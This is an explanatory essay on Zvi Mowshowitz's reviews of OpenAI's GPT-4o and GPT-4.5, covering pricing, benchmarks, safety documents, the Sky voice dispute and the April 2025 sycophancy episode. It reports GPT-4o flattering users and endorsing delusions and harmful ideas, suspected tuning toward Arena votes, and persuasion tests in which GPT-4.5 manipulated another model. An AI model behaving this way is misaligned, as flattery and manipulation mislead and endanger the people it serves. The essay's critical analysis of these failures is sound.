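# Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5

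## The two models and the two reviews

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is mainly about artificial intelligence. His weekly update begins with what he calls mundane utility, the everyday practical usefulness of AI, and also covers ordinary harms, new products and the risk of catastrophe. In a 2024 podcast interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as someone who had spent as much time as anyone in the world tracking AI over the previous two years. A short online profile, Yespress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, gives his probability of an AI catastrophe as 60 to 70 percent. He still uses AI willingly, reviews important new models as they come out, and tells his readers which ones are worth paying for.

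Two of those reviews concern models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. GPT-4o, which came out on 13 May 2024, was faster and cheaper than the model before it and about as clever. GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February 2025, was the largest model OpenAI had released, and its price was correspondingly high. Both answer straight away, without first working through the problem in writing. According to Axios' *GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its last model of this sort.

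The distinction comes from how companies train these models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection and in the process picks up facts, grammar and some feel for style. The model can then continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training teaches it the manner and skills of one. OpenAI (2025) names two standard post-training methods in GPT-4.5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

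Reasoning models are further trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's first, o1, came out between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) treats pretraining and reasoning as two separate ways to improve a model, and it reports test scores for both kinds. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 percent and the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3. On SimpleQA, a set of short but hard factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5 percent and o3-mini scored 15. A bigger pretraining run gives a model more knowledge, but it helps much less with problems that take a page of working.

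### GPT-4o

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". ChatGPT already had a voice feature, but it passed speech through three models: one transcribed it, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) puts the average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The middle model received only a transcript, so it could not pick up tone of voice or tell several speakers apart, and it could not laugh or sing. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, images and sound, and it responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person does in conversation.

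Almost none of this was available at launch on 13 May. Users could put in text and images and get text back; OpenAI promised the new voice mode to paying subscribers "in the coming weeks". According to OpenAI, the new model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, in English and in computer code, at twice the speed and half the price. Free users of ChatGPT, who had previously had only GPT-3.5, also got access. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Hello GPT-4o* that OpenAI had never before given its best model directly to non-paying customers.

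Developers pay by the token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, and OpenAI's sample greeting of 17 words comes to 24 tokens. Other languages used to need many more tokens for the same text. GPT-4o introduced a new way of splitting text into tokens, which cut the same greeting in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33. Since OpenAI also halved the price per token, the cost of sending the Gujarati greeting to the model fell by a factor of almost nine, much more than the headline 50 percent. The new method made little difference for English.

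Before GPT-4o was publicly named, it answered questions for some weeks as "gpt2-chatbot" on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. These ratings measure which answers people liked, and in his review of GPT-4o, Mowshowitz raised the question of whether those were also the better answers.

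### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", saying that it was still finding out what the model could do. Developers and subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan got it first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had wanted to include the cheaper Plus plan from the first day but had run out of GPUs, the chips that run these models. Plus subscribers were to get access a week later. The model accepted text and images but had no voice mode. OpenAI would not commit to selling GPT-4.5 to developers in the long term, because each answer took so much computing power.

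OpenAI's own testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's between 56.8 and 63.2 percent of the time, depending on the kind of question. This equals an Elo lead of roughly 48 to 94 points, which is noticeable, though a user who saw only a few answers from each model could easily miss it. The difference in price was more obvious. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) compares GPT-4.5's prices with those of OpenAI's other models, including GPT-4o, which had become cheaper since its launch.

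| Price per million tokens | Text in | Text out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $2.50 | $10 |
| o1 (reasoning model), February 2025 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | $75 | $150 |

In February 2025, GPT-4.5 therefore cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o to read a text and 15 times as much to write one. Willison had GPT-4.5 summarise a long discussion from the programmers' forum Hacker News, using about 25,800 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens. The job cost $2.11 and took just over two and a half minutes. At GPT-4o's rates it would have cost about eight cents. Mowshowitz firmly preferred to judge such costs by the dollar amount rather than by the ratio, which here was nearly 30 to 1.

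### How Mowshowitz builds a review

Mowshowitz starts each review with OpenAI's announcement, which he quotes at length and argues with. Then he reads whatever OpenAI has published on safety. GPT-4.5 had a full system card, but for GPT-4o OpenAI had published only a short scorecard of ratings under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and promised the system card for later. He then turns to benchmarks, both OpenAI's and those that outsiders had run in time.

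Much of each review consists of quoted reactions, mostly short social media posts, with Mowshowitz's comments in between. In May 2024 he sorted the reactions under headings for people who were impressed, unimpressed or "anti-impressed", meaning they thought the new model had got worse at something. In 2025 he sorted them into positive and negative. His own trials are brief and informal. When he tested whether GPT-4o would give out contact details, it gave a named man's but not Mowshowitz's. He also had GPT-4.5 help edit his review of it, and found this slightly useful. He put his verdict at the top of the GPT-4.5 review, so the rest reads as supporting evidence.

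In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an August 2025 post about a later OpenAI release, Mowshowitz calls it his tradition to present representative and noteworthy reactions so that readers can see how opinion is spread. He had to cut more than usual that time, and tried to keep the proportions of the original sample. By March 2026 he relied on the method even more. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, he argued that benchmarks had never been less useful for choosing between the top models, and that one had to try the models and gather other people's reports, including contradictory ones.

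This works well for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. Within days of GPT-4o's release, people had noticed that it made mistakes on altered versions of famous riddles. In one riddle, a surgeon who is not a boy's father says "he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the surgeon was plainly the father, GPT-4o still answered "mother", while other models answered correctly. No standard benchmark covered this, but anyone with an account could repeat the experiment, so a handful of posts is enough to establish this kind of failure.

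A handful of posts cannot establish how common an opinion is, or whether a model is better on average. Mowshowitz quotes people who post about AI, and he picks from the posts he happens to see. He knows that this pool is skewed. When he polled his followers about GPT-5.4, he warned that they were presumably biased towards Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. His selection can also favour or disfavour a model. One reader, commenting on the copy of *On GPT-4.5* on the forum LessWrong, was surprised that he had left out the examples collected by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. The reader thought these were among the clearest demonstrations of what the model did better, so omitting them made GPT-4.5 look worse than it might have.

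The price of GPT-4.5 narrowed the pool further. In the first days, only developers, $200 subscribers and testers with early access could try the model, and these people are unusually keen on new models. A few had a stake in it. One positive reaction comes from an "Aiden Clark", with no affiliation given, who appears to be the Aidan Clark whom OpenAI lists under executive leadership in the GPT-4.5 credits. Mowshowitz does warn readers, on the newsletter's general information page, that he shortens quotations without marking the changes and works too fast to check everything.

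The other limitation is how soon Mowshowitz wrote the reviews. The latest dated reaction in the GPT-4.5 review is from 28 February, one day after the release. When Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding AI critic, dismissed GPT-4.5 on the afternoon it came out, Mowshowitz himself replied that this was far too early for an informed opinion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that launch day is the worst day to review a model, because there is too much the reviewer doesn't know. The problem was more basic with GPT-4o, because only OpenAI and its testers could use the voice features at that point. Mowshowitz sensibly treated the model's speed and price as established facts, and everything that rested on a demonstration as a promise.

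### The two verdicts

Mowshowitz thought GPT-4o made AI much more useful but not much more intelligent. Few disputed the point about intelligence. Willison saw no huge leap either, and OpenAI itself presented the model as a step towards "practical usability". Unlike many of the people he quoted, Mowshowitz did not count this against the model. Critics who had hoped for GPT-5 saw the launch as a sign that progress was stalling, but he thought cheaper, faster and more convenient AI was a real advance and, given his fears, a welcome kind.

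Mowshowitz found GPT-4.5 harder to judge. He tentatively concluded that it was a different kind of model with its own uses, rather than an impressive step up in intelligence or an expensive, slow disappointment. He credited it with verbal intelligence, detailed knowledge, an ability to adapt to context, and better taste in writing, but told readers not to use it for code or for anything that needs a reasoning model.

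*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), published in the business magazine Fortune on the evening of the release, was blunter. According to its headline, the model's capabilities already lagged those of competitors. Mowshowitz could have accepted most of that, since he too found the benchmark results disappointing. He disagreed about what the benchmarks left out, but his verdict is hard to check because he admitted that he could recognise what was special about GPT-4.5 but could not describe it precisely. Detailed knowledge is the only strength on his list that OpenAI's published tests measured at all directly, and GPT-4.5 scored 62.5 percent on SimpleQA, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. To judge the other strengths, a reader in March 2025 had to trust his impressions or pay for a subscription and try the model.

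## Capability, price and risk

Mowshowitz could welcome GPT-4o despite his fears because he separates mundane utility from how intelligent a model is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that is faster and cheaper, and that can also see and hear, is more useful.
2. These changes do not make the model much smarter.
3. The danger of catastrophe comes mainly from smarter models.
4. GPT-4o therefore brings large benefits at little extra risk.

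Mowshowitz thought GPT-4o made the biggest difference to free users, and he expected this to change public opinion of AI quite a lot. Its audio and vision features interested him too, although he preferred typing to talking. The model can preserve more nuance when translating speech because it picks up tone of voice, and it can use a phone's camera to watch for a taxi. He also saw the release as support for a forecast that companies would keep finding ways to make models more useful even if the models stopped getting smarter.

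It is less clear that usefulness and danger can be kept apart. James Miller, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI's ability to give away a much better service showed that it could keep costs down, and that this brought the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, a little closer. Mowshowitz noted that free users supply data for improving later models. He also took the gains in speed and cost as some evidence that progress in core intelligence had not stalled. If cheap models help pay for smarter ones, GPT-4o adds to the danger indirectly, and Mowshowitz's argument does not cover that risk because it addresses only GPT-4o itself.

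Mowshowitz also raised an exception to the idea that danger comes mainly from intelligence. People might use GPT-4o on a large scale to read faces, body language and tone of voice, then use what they learn to make decisions about others or persuade them more effectively. He treated this as an ordinary problem to deal with when it arises, but warned that the jump in persuasiveness might not be small. A model could gain this power through better perception, without reasoning any better.

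OpenAI later tested how well GPT-4.5 could manipulate GPT-4o. In one test, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57 percent of conversations, more than any other model tested, often by asking for only two or three dollars. In another test, the model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without realizing it is being tricked. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for deep research, OpenAI's research agent. But GPT-4.5 did worse than deep research and the other reasoning models on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

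The ability to persuade does not simply follow the ability to solve hard problems. These tests are weak evidence about people because the victim was always another AI model. OpenAI acknowledged that real influence campaigns often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a short game does not test. Mowshowitz noticed the increase in persuasion and did not find it very worrying. His premise still seems reasonable for catastrophes that require an AI to plan, hack or design weapons, but it is much weaker for harm an AI does by talking to people.

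### How much smarter was GPT-4o?

Mowshowitz rated GPT-4o at about "4.25", on a scale where GPT-4 is 4 and a "5-level model" is one good enough to deserve the name GPT-5. He based this impression mainly on votes in Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by roughly as much as Claude Opus, Anthropic's top model, led the smaller Claude Sonnet. He found GPT-4o's results in these votes suspiciously good. Fixed benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions and a program marks the answers, showed a more modest improvement. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, GPT-4o scored lower than an earlier GPT-4.

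William Fedus of OpenAI gave a reason for a higher estimate, pointing out that easy questions limit how far ahead a model can get on the Arena. If both answers are correct, or voters can't tell which is wrong, they vote on style. Suppose four questions in five are like this and voters split evenly on them. A model that wins every remaining question still wins only 60 percent overall, an Elo lead of about 70 points. Mowshowitz accepted the point but thought the limit mattered less on the Arena than on fixed benchmarks, because people ask harder questions as models improve.

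Style could also produce a lead by the same arithmetic. Suppose instead that the new model is no better on the hard questions, but voters prefer it on 60 percent of the easy ones because they like its manner. It then wins 58 percent overall and leads by about 56 points. Nobody could distinguish these two models by their ratings alone.

Mowshowitz considered whether GPT-4o was better in ways that fixed benchmarks missed, or whether OpenAI had trained it towards whatever earns users' approval, which would make it seem stronger than it was. The latter would be a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Flattery is one way to win approval, but confident phrasing or a pleasant layout could work too.

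Mowshowitz found several signs that GPT-4o had got worse at things Arena voters might not notice. One was that it failed altered versions of riddles such as the surgeon puzzle. He thought it had learned the famous answer without learning why it was right. But he was glad that OpenAI had evidently not checked the standard riddles before release, since training on them would have hidden the problem. The failure is evidence of shallow pattern matching, and only indirect evidence of training for the Arena.

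GPT-4o also tended to keep answering an earlier question after the user had asked a new one. Some users blamed ChatGPT's memory feature, but Mowshowitz disagreed because that feature carries information between conversations and the repetition happened within one. Others, including Gwern, had noticed that the problem was suddenly much more common with GPT-4o, although the memory feature had not changed.

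Sully Omarr, a developer, spent an hour trying variations of one prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo passed 50 times out of 50, while GPT-4o failed about 35 times out of 50, a gap too large to be luck. Another user objected that Omarr had probably tailored his instructions to GPT-4 Turbo over time. Omarr replied that he was already rewriting them and had to be far more specific. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o was a poor drop-in replacement for him, but not that it followed instructions worse once a developer had adapted to it.

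It remains unclear why the Arena score was so high. Mowshowitz acknowledged that any new model is likely to do some things worse than its predecessor, but he worried that OpenAI had deliberately accepted these losses in exchange for votes. By the time he reviewed GPT-4.5, he considered the Arena "mostly useless" and was surprised that it had stayed useful for so long. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who said that AI companies had begun to overfit to the Arena, in some cases by using its rankings directly in training. Karpathy still considered it more or less acceptable because there was nothing better. His account makes the suspicion about GPT-4o more plausible, but he was describing the industry in 2025, not OpenAI's choices a year earlier.

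### What an answer is worth

Mowshowitz defended GPT-4.5 even though it was expensive and slow. He called its price dirt cheap in absolute terms. If a person is going to use the answer, the sensible comparison is with the cost of getting the same amount of intelligence from a human.

At February 2025 prices, a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output (about 750 words) cost $0.30 with GPT-4.5, split evenly between input and output. The same request cost $0.015 with GPT-4o, half a cent for input and one cent for output. GPT-4.5 was 20 times as expensive, but the difference was 28.5 cents. Someone whose time is worth $30 an hour earns that in 34 seconds, and needs about three minutes just to read the answer. The better model is worth the extra cost if it saves this person a minute of rewriting.

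This is a good argument for one person reading one answer, but it should also include waiting time. Willison waited 112 seconds for GPT-4.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. If the user sits and waits, an extra half minute of delay is about as big a drawback as the higher price.

The argument fails for software that makes millions of calls. A million requests of the same size would cost $300,000 with GPT-4.5 and $15,000 with GPT-4o. A company that wants to sort customer emails has no reason to pay the extra $285,000 if the cheaper model sorts them well enough. Mowshowitz limited his advice to people who talk to the model directly or use its output themselves, and he added that GPT-4.5 would often be the wrong tool.

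Even for one person, Mowshowitz's comparison with human labour proves less than he suggests. It shows that both models are cheap, but the buyer is choosing between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, not between GPT-4.5 and a human expert. The buyer has to decide whether GPT-4.5's answer is worth an extra 28.5 cents. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4o's answer roughly four times in ten, so GPT-4.5's was often no better. Mowshowitz's review includes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, among the positive reactions as a happy user of GPT-4.5. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Lambert said that he would keep using the model for its reliability, but that it was not worth paying more for because OpenAI's other paid products offered far more value.

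Lambert also compared GPT-4.5's price with those of earlier models. In 2023, the version of GPT-4 that could handle the longest texts cost $60 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens, so the sample request would have cost 24 cents. By his figures, GPT-4o was about ten times cheaper than the original GPT-4, and he expected the price of models like GPT-4.5 to fall similarly. On this view, GPT-4.5's price was normal for a very large new model, and users had got used to smaller ones.

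### OpenAI withdraws the model

When OpenAI warned that it might not keep selling GPT-4.5 to developers, Mowshowitz thought the obvious answer was to charge more, and asked the company to let people pay for good models. He wrote that it would be a tragedy to withdraw GPT-4.5 without replacing it with something that did similar things. Altman said it was the first model that people had emailed him about, asking OpenAI to promise never to stop offering it.

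GPT-4.5 was available to developers for four and a half months. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, shows that the company gave notice on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the release, and ended their access on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement. In its announcement of that model, OpenAI (2025) said GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay. The company promised to carry GPT-4.5's creativity, humour and writing quality into future models.

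That promise implies that GPT-4.1 did not fully replace the qualities Mowshowitz valued. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-4.1 as a specialised model that excels at coding, one of the jobs he had told readers not to use GPT-4.5 for. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in his own tests but came nowhere near GPT-4.5. Another was sad to lose GPT-4.5 but had already become hesitant to use it because of the cost.

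GPT-4.5 lasted longer in ChatGPT, though perhaps not continuously. A user in the same forum thread complained that it had disappeared from the app when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If so, OpenAI brought it back, because paying users could still select it through their settings in May 2026. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 27 June, 16 months after the model's release. The company cited limited usage and said it wanted to serve its newer models better.

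This history fits the price argument fairly well. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers, many of whom build software that makes many calls to a model, and kept it for almost another year in ChatGPT, where a person reads each answer. But "limited usage" also suggests that few people still chose GPT-4.5 once newer models were available, even when they had already paid for a subscription.

### The safety documents

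Mowshowitz was mostly satisfied with the safety work on GPT-4o. OpenAI rated none of the risks in its Preparedness Framework above medium, and he thought this was right for a model not substantially smarter than its predecessor. More than 70 outside experts, in fields such as social psychology and misinformation, had looked for problems with the new forms of input and output. He was less happy that OpenAI had disclosed so little about how it arrived at the ratings.

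He also approved of the staged release, in which speech was to start with only a few preset voices, because it gives the company a better chance of seeing which feature caused a problem. But he would not rely on this, because people take time to work out what they can do with a new feature, and the harm may appear long after the release that made it possible.

GPT-4.5's risk ratings were lower than those of the reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the risk as medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy, the ability to act and acquire resources without human help. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The biological rating was medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.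 In cybersecurity, it solved 53 percent of high-school-level hacking challenges but only 2 percent of professional-level ones. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-4.5 for deceptive behaviour and judged the risk lower than with o1.

Mowshowitz accepted OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4.5 brought no significant new risks, but he thought the US government's AI Safety Institute needed to be involved because OpenAI had tested for nuclear risks without access to classified information. He also wondered what would happen once OpenAI combined GPT-4.5 with reasoning, as it planned to do in GPT-5. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that its tests had missed.

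### "Not a frontier model"

Mowshowitz's one real objection was to a sentence in the original system card, where OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" but also called it the company's largest language model. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, pointed this out, and Mowshowitz took up the complaint. Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted the statement within hours without making its reasons clear.

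OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 introduced no new frontier capabilities compared with its reasoning models, and its test results mostly support this. But in the launch announcement, OpenAI placed the model "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", its term for what pretraining does. Lambert considered GPT-4.5 a frontier model because it was the biggest that the general public had been able to test. OpenAI's statement in the card was about dangerous capabilities, while its critics were thinking of the model's size and what it could newly do.

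The choice of yardstick matters because OpenAI has made safety promises that cover only frontier models. In 2023 it signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Where these mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to OpenAI's published text. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI and other companies made further commitments, including to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing a model's risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Three weeks before it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reaffirmed the promises it made in Seoul and at the earlier summit in Bletchley.

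GPT-4.5 is hard to classify under either wording. It knew more facts than OpenAI's reasoning models but was worse at mathematics, so a company could argue either way about whether it was "overall more powerful". The Seoul definition is broader because a model only has to match the best models, but it gives no rule for a model that matches them in some areas and not in others. Under both wordings, the company makes the first judgement about its own model.

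Mowshowitz asked OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to adopt a rule that any future model trained with more computing power than its predecessors would automatically count as one. Such a rule is practical because a company knows how much computing power it is using before it knows what the model can do, and testing may not reveal everything. Mowshowitz's proposal would still let capable small models qualify by their abilities. This addresses a possible objection that size is a poor guide to risk, since small reasoning models such as o3-mini were better than GPT-4.5 at much of what OpenAI's danger tests measure.

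OpenAI ran its usual evaluations on GPT-4.5 and published the results, so the deleted sentence did not excuse the model from testing. The concern was the precedent, because a company that can decide case by case which models are at the frontier can also decide when its promises apply. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Ord or Mowshowitz, or to have issued the statement he wanted. In April 2025 it revised the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories, but that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose).

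OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework takes its definition of a frontier model from California's frontier AI law, and also covers models that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Both laws use the computing power used in training as a criterion, which is close to the rule Mowshowitz had asked for.

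## Personality and taste, from the voice demo to GPT-4.5's writing

GPT-4o's manner annoyed Mowshowitz more than anything else about the model, and neither OpenAI's risk ratings nor its published benchmarks covered it. In the launch videos, people talk to the model on a phone, interrupt it, show it things through the camera and get it to sing. Mowshowitz called the interface a giant leap forward. He has never understood why his wife tries to talk to her iPhone, but a model that could keep up a conversation excited even him.

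The way GPT-4o talked in its voice demo made Mowshowitz shudder. It wrapped its answers in banter and fake amusement, and complimented a user on hailing a taxi. He compared this to Californian false cheer, multiplied by ten and without any possibility of sincerity. The compliments also wasted time, since a listener can't skip them as a reader can. In another video, the model commented so coyly on a man's appearance before a job interview that Mowshowitz asked what the point was. He thought people should be able to get useful information from an AI without the careful politeness they expect from each other. When Google showed its own talking assistant a day later, he heard the same forced enthusiasm, though it seemed slightly less bad.

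The tutoring video shows why this matters beyond being irritating. Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, has GPT-4o help his son Imran with a simple right-triangle problem. To Mowshowitz, the boy seemed lost, or was acting lost, and a good tutor would have noticed and tried to help. The model instead named things, let him mumble his way through and praised him, which Mowshowitz found absurd. Benjamin Riley, an education writer he quotes, noticed that the model also talked over Imran while he was working out what a hypotenuse is, and confused matters by referring to "side alpha" when alpha was an angle.

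Other viewers saw a breakthrough. The economics writer Noah Smith compared the model to the illustrated primer in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, a book that teaches a girl by adapting to her. Mowshowitz replied that the video had a willing student, a teacher in the room and a very easy problem, and that anyone with the first two doesn't need AI. He was still happy to let his own children try it. OpenAI chose this lesson to show the model at its best, so it is fair evidence of what the company thought good tutoring looked like, though one staged lesson can't show whether children learn from GPT-4o.

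Mowshowitz guessed that ChatGPT had the manner largely because people like it and vote for it in Chatbot Arena, or because it brought better publicity. He hoped to switch it off with custom instructions, a setting in which users tell ChatGPT how to behave. He expected the vast majority of people never to touch that setting, so they would get whatever default OpenAI chose.

### *Her* and the voice called Sky

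The voice in the demo caused a separate dispute. In the 2013 film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Altman has called it his favourite film, and around the time of the demo he posted the single word "her". Many people thought that Sky, the ChatGPT voice in the demo, sounded like Johansson. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May 2024. The next day, Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demo.

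In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson* (2024), Mowshowitz listed ten facts he considered undisputed. In his order, Altman asks Johansson to provide a voice because of *Her*, she refuses, and OpenAI creates Sky, a voice that most people think sounds like hers. Altman then posts "her", the company asks Johansson again, and two days later it launches Sky. This order suggests that OpenAI made Sky to replace Johansson after she refused. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had lied when it denied that the resemblance was intended. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, had made the same denial to a reporter.

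The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* gives a different sequence, based on documents, recordings and interviews with people involved in the casting. OpenAI hired the actress behind Sky months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. In brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. OpenAI first released Sky and four other voices in September 2023.

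Most of Mowshowitz's list is accurate. Altman approached Johansson twice, she refused the first time, he posted the word, and OpenAI kept denying that it had copied her. But OpenAI did not launch Sky two days after asking her again. The voice had been in ChatGPT for about eight months, and only the model using it was new. Mowshowitz could have noticed this, because his post quotes a journalist who heard Sky in September 2023 and asked an OpenAI executive about the likeness. He also wrote that Johansson had turned Altman down again before the demo, but in her statement, which he reprints, she says the system came out before they could connect.

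The new dates greatly weaken the inference that OpenAI made Sky because Johansson had refused. They don't prove that the likeness was an accident, since a company can choose an actress for a resemblance without telling her. Joanne Jang, who leads OpenAI's work on model behaviour, told The Washington Post that Murati alone made the decisions and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting. Some of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and the agent spoke anonymously. Still, it supports OpenAI's statement that Sky was a different actress using her own voice, and Altman's approaches to Johansson were not enough to support Mowshowitz's charge of lying. Those approaches and the "her" post do show that Altman wanted people to associate the product with the film.

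Mowshowitz also asked GPT-4o how likely a coincidence was. He gave it some of the evidence Johansson's lawyers would use, along with OpenAI's denials, and it answered under 10 percent. His post doesn't account for when OpenAI hired the actress, so this estimate adds little.

### Would Johansson have had a case?

Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, was confident that she would, and cited two precedents. In the 1980s, the singer Bette Midler refused to sing one of her songs for a Ford advertisement, so the company hired an impersonator. A federal appeals court ruled that imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice without her consent was unlawful. In 1990, a jury awarded the singer Tom Waits $2.475 million from the snack company Frito-Lay and its advertising agency, which had used a performer who imitated Waits in his stage act.

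Both advertisers hired somebody to imitate a particular singer, and Ford did so after Midler refused. The records suggest that OpenAI did neither, which makes the parallel with Midler much looser than Mowshowitz thought. He had considered that the actress might simply have used her natural voice, and still doubted that OpenAI would win. Mitch Glazier, who heads the American recording industry's trade association, told The Washington Post that Johansson might have a strong case. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, said a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify the voice as hers, and that OpenAI would have to explain why Altman contacted her two days before the demo.

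Two of Mowshowitz's arguments don't depend on when OpenAI hired anyone. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that any broad release of synthetic voices should come with a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. He thought Johansson belonged at the top of such a list, so OpenAI should have caught the resemblance before the demo even if it was accidental. He also argued that a company that auditions 400 people for five places can find a close soundalike without asking anyone to imitate anybody, then have that voice say anything at almost no cost, so a law that forbids only deliberate imitation gives performers very little protection.

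A reader commenting on *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson* took the opposite view: many people sound like Johansson, and a company should be free to hire one of them as long as it doesn't train on her recordings. The objection is serious because a broad rule could stop the Sky actress from selling her own voice. The actress said that the backlash felt personal at times, and that people who know her well had never compared her to Johansson. Mowshowitz thought Altman's original idea was good, and wanted users to be able to rent a Johansson voice if she chose to offer one, with most or all of the money going to her. This arrangement wouldn't resolve the conflict, but it would remove much of the temptation to imitate her voice.

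The casting story also complicates his guess about why the model was so cheerful, because OpenAI probably chose part of that manner deliberately, well before anyone voted on GPT-4o. Its casting call asked for voices that were "warm, engaging (and) charismatic", and Jang worked with a film director on ChatGPT's personality, including how it should turn down a user who asked it to be his girlfriend.

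### The update of April 2025

Better evidence for Mowshowitz's guess came a year later. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained about sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with people even when this makes its answers less accurate or useful. According to VentureBeat (2025), the model supported delusions, self-isolation and harmful business ideas. Altman admitted that recent updates had made it "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

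An OpenAI employee at first blamed those instructions, the hidden text that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. Willison (2025) published the differences between the old and new versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, and the old version told the model to adapt to the user as the conversation went on. But OpenAI soon traced the problem to the signals used to reward answers in reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

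OpenAI's checks made matters worse. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed their doubts. It went with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thought the backlash was reasonable and argued that the problem went well beyond training methods.

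Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had explained so much, but called its release process close to a "five alarm fire". He wanted to give the expert testers a veto, so that anyone who wanted to release a model over their objections would have to persuade them first. OpenAI went partway, promising to block releases over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good. But it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up votes as a reward, a practice Mowshowitz considered the underlying mistake. He largely agreed with Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, who considered a model that learns to cheat on maths problems a tolerable nuisance but thought one trained on users' approval would learn to manipulate people.

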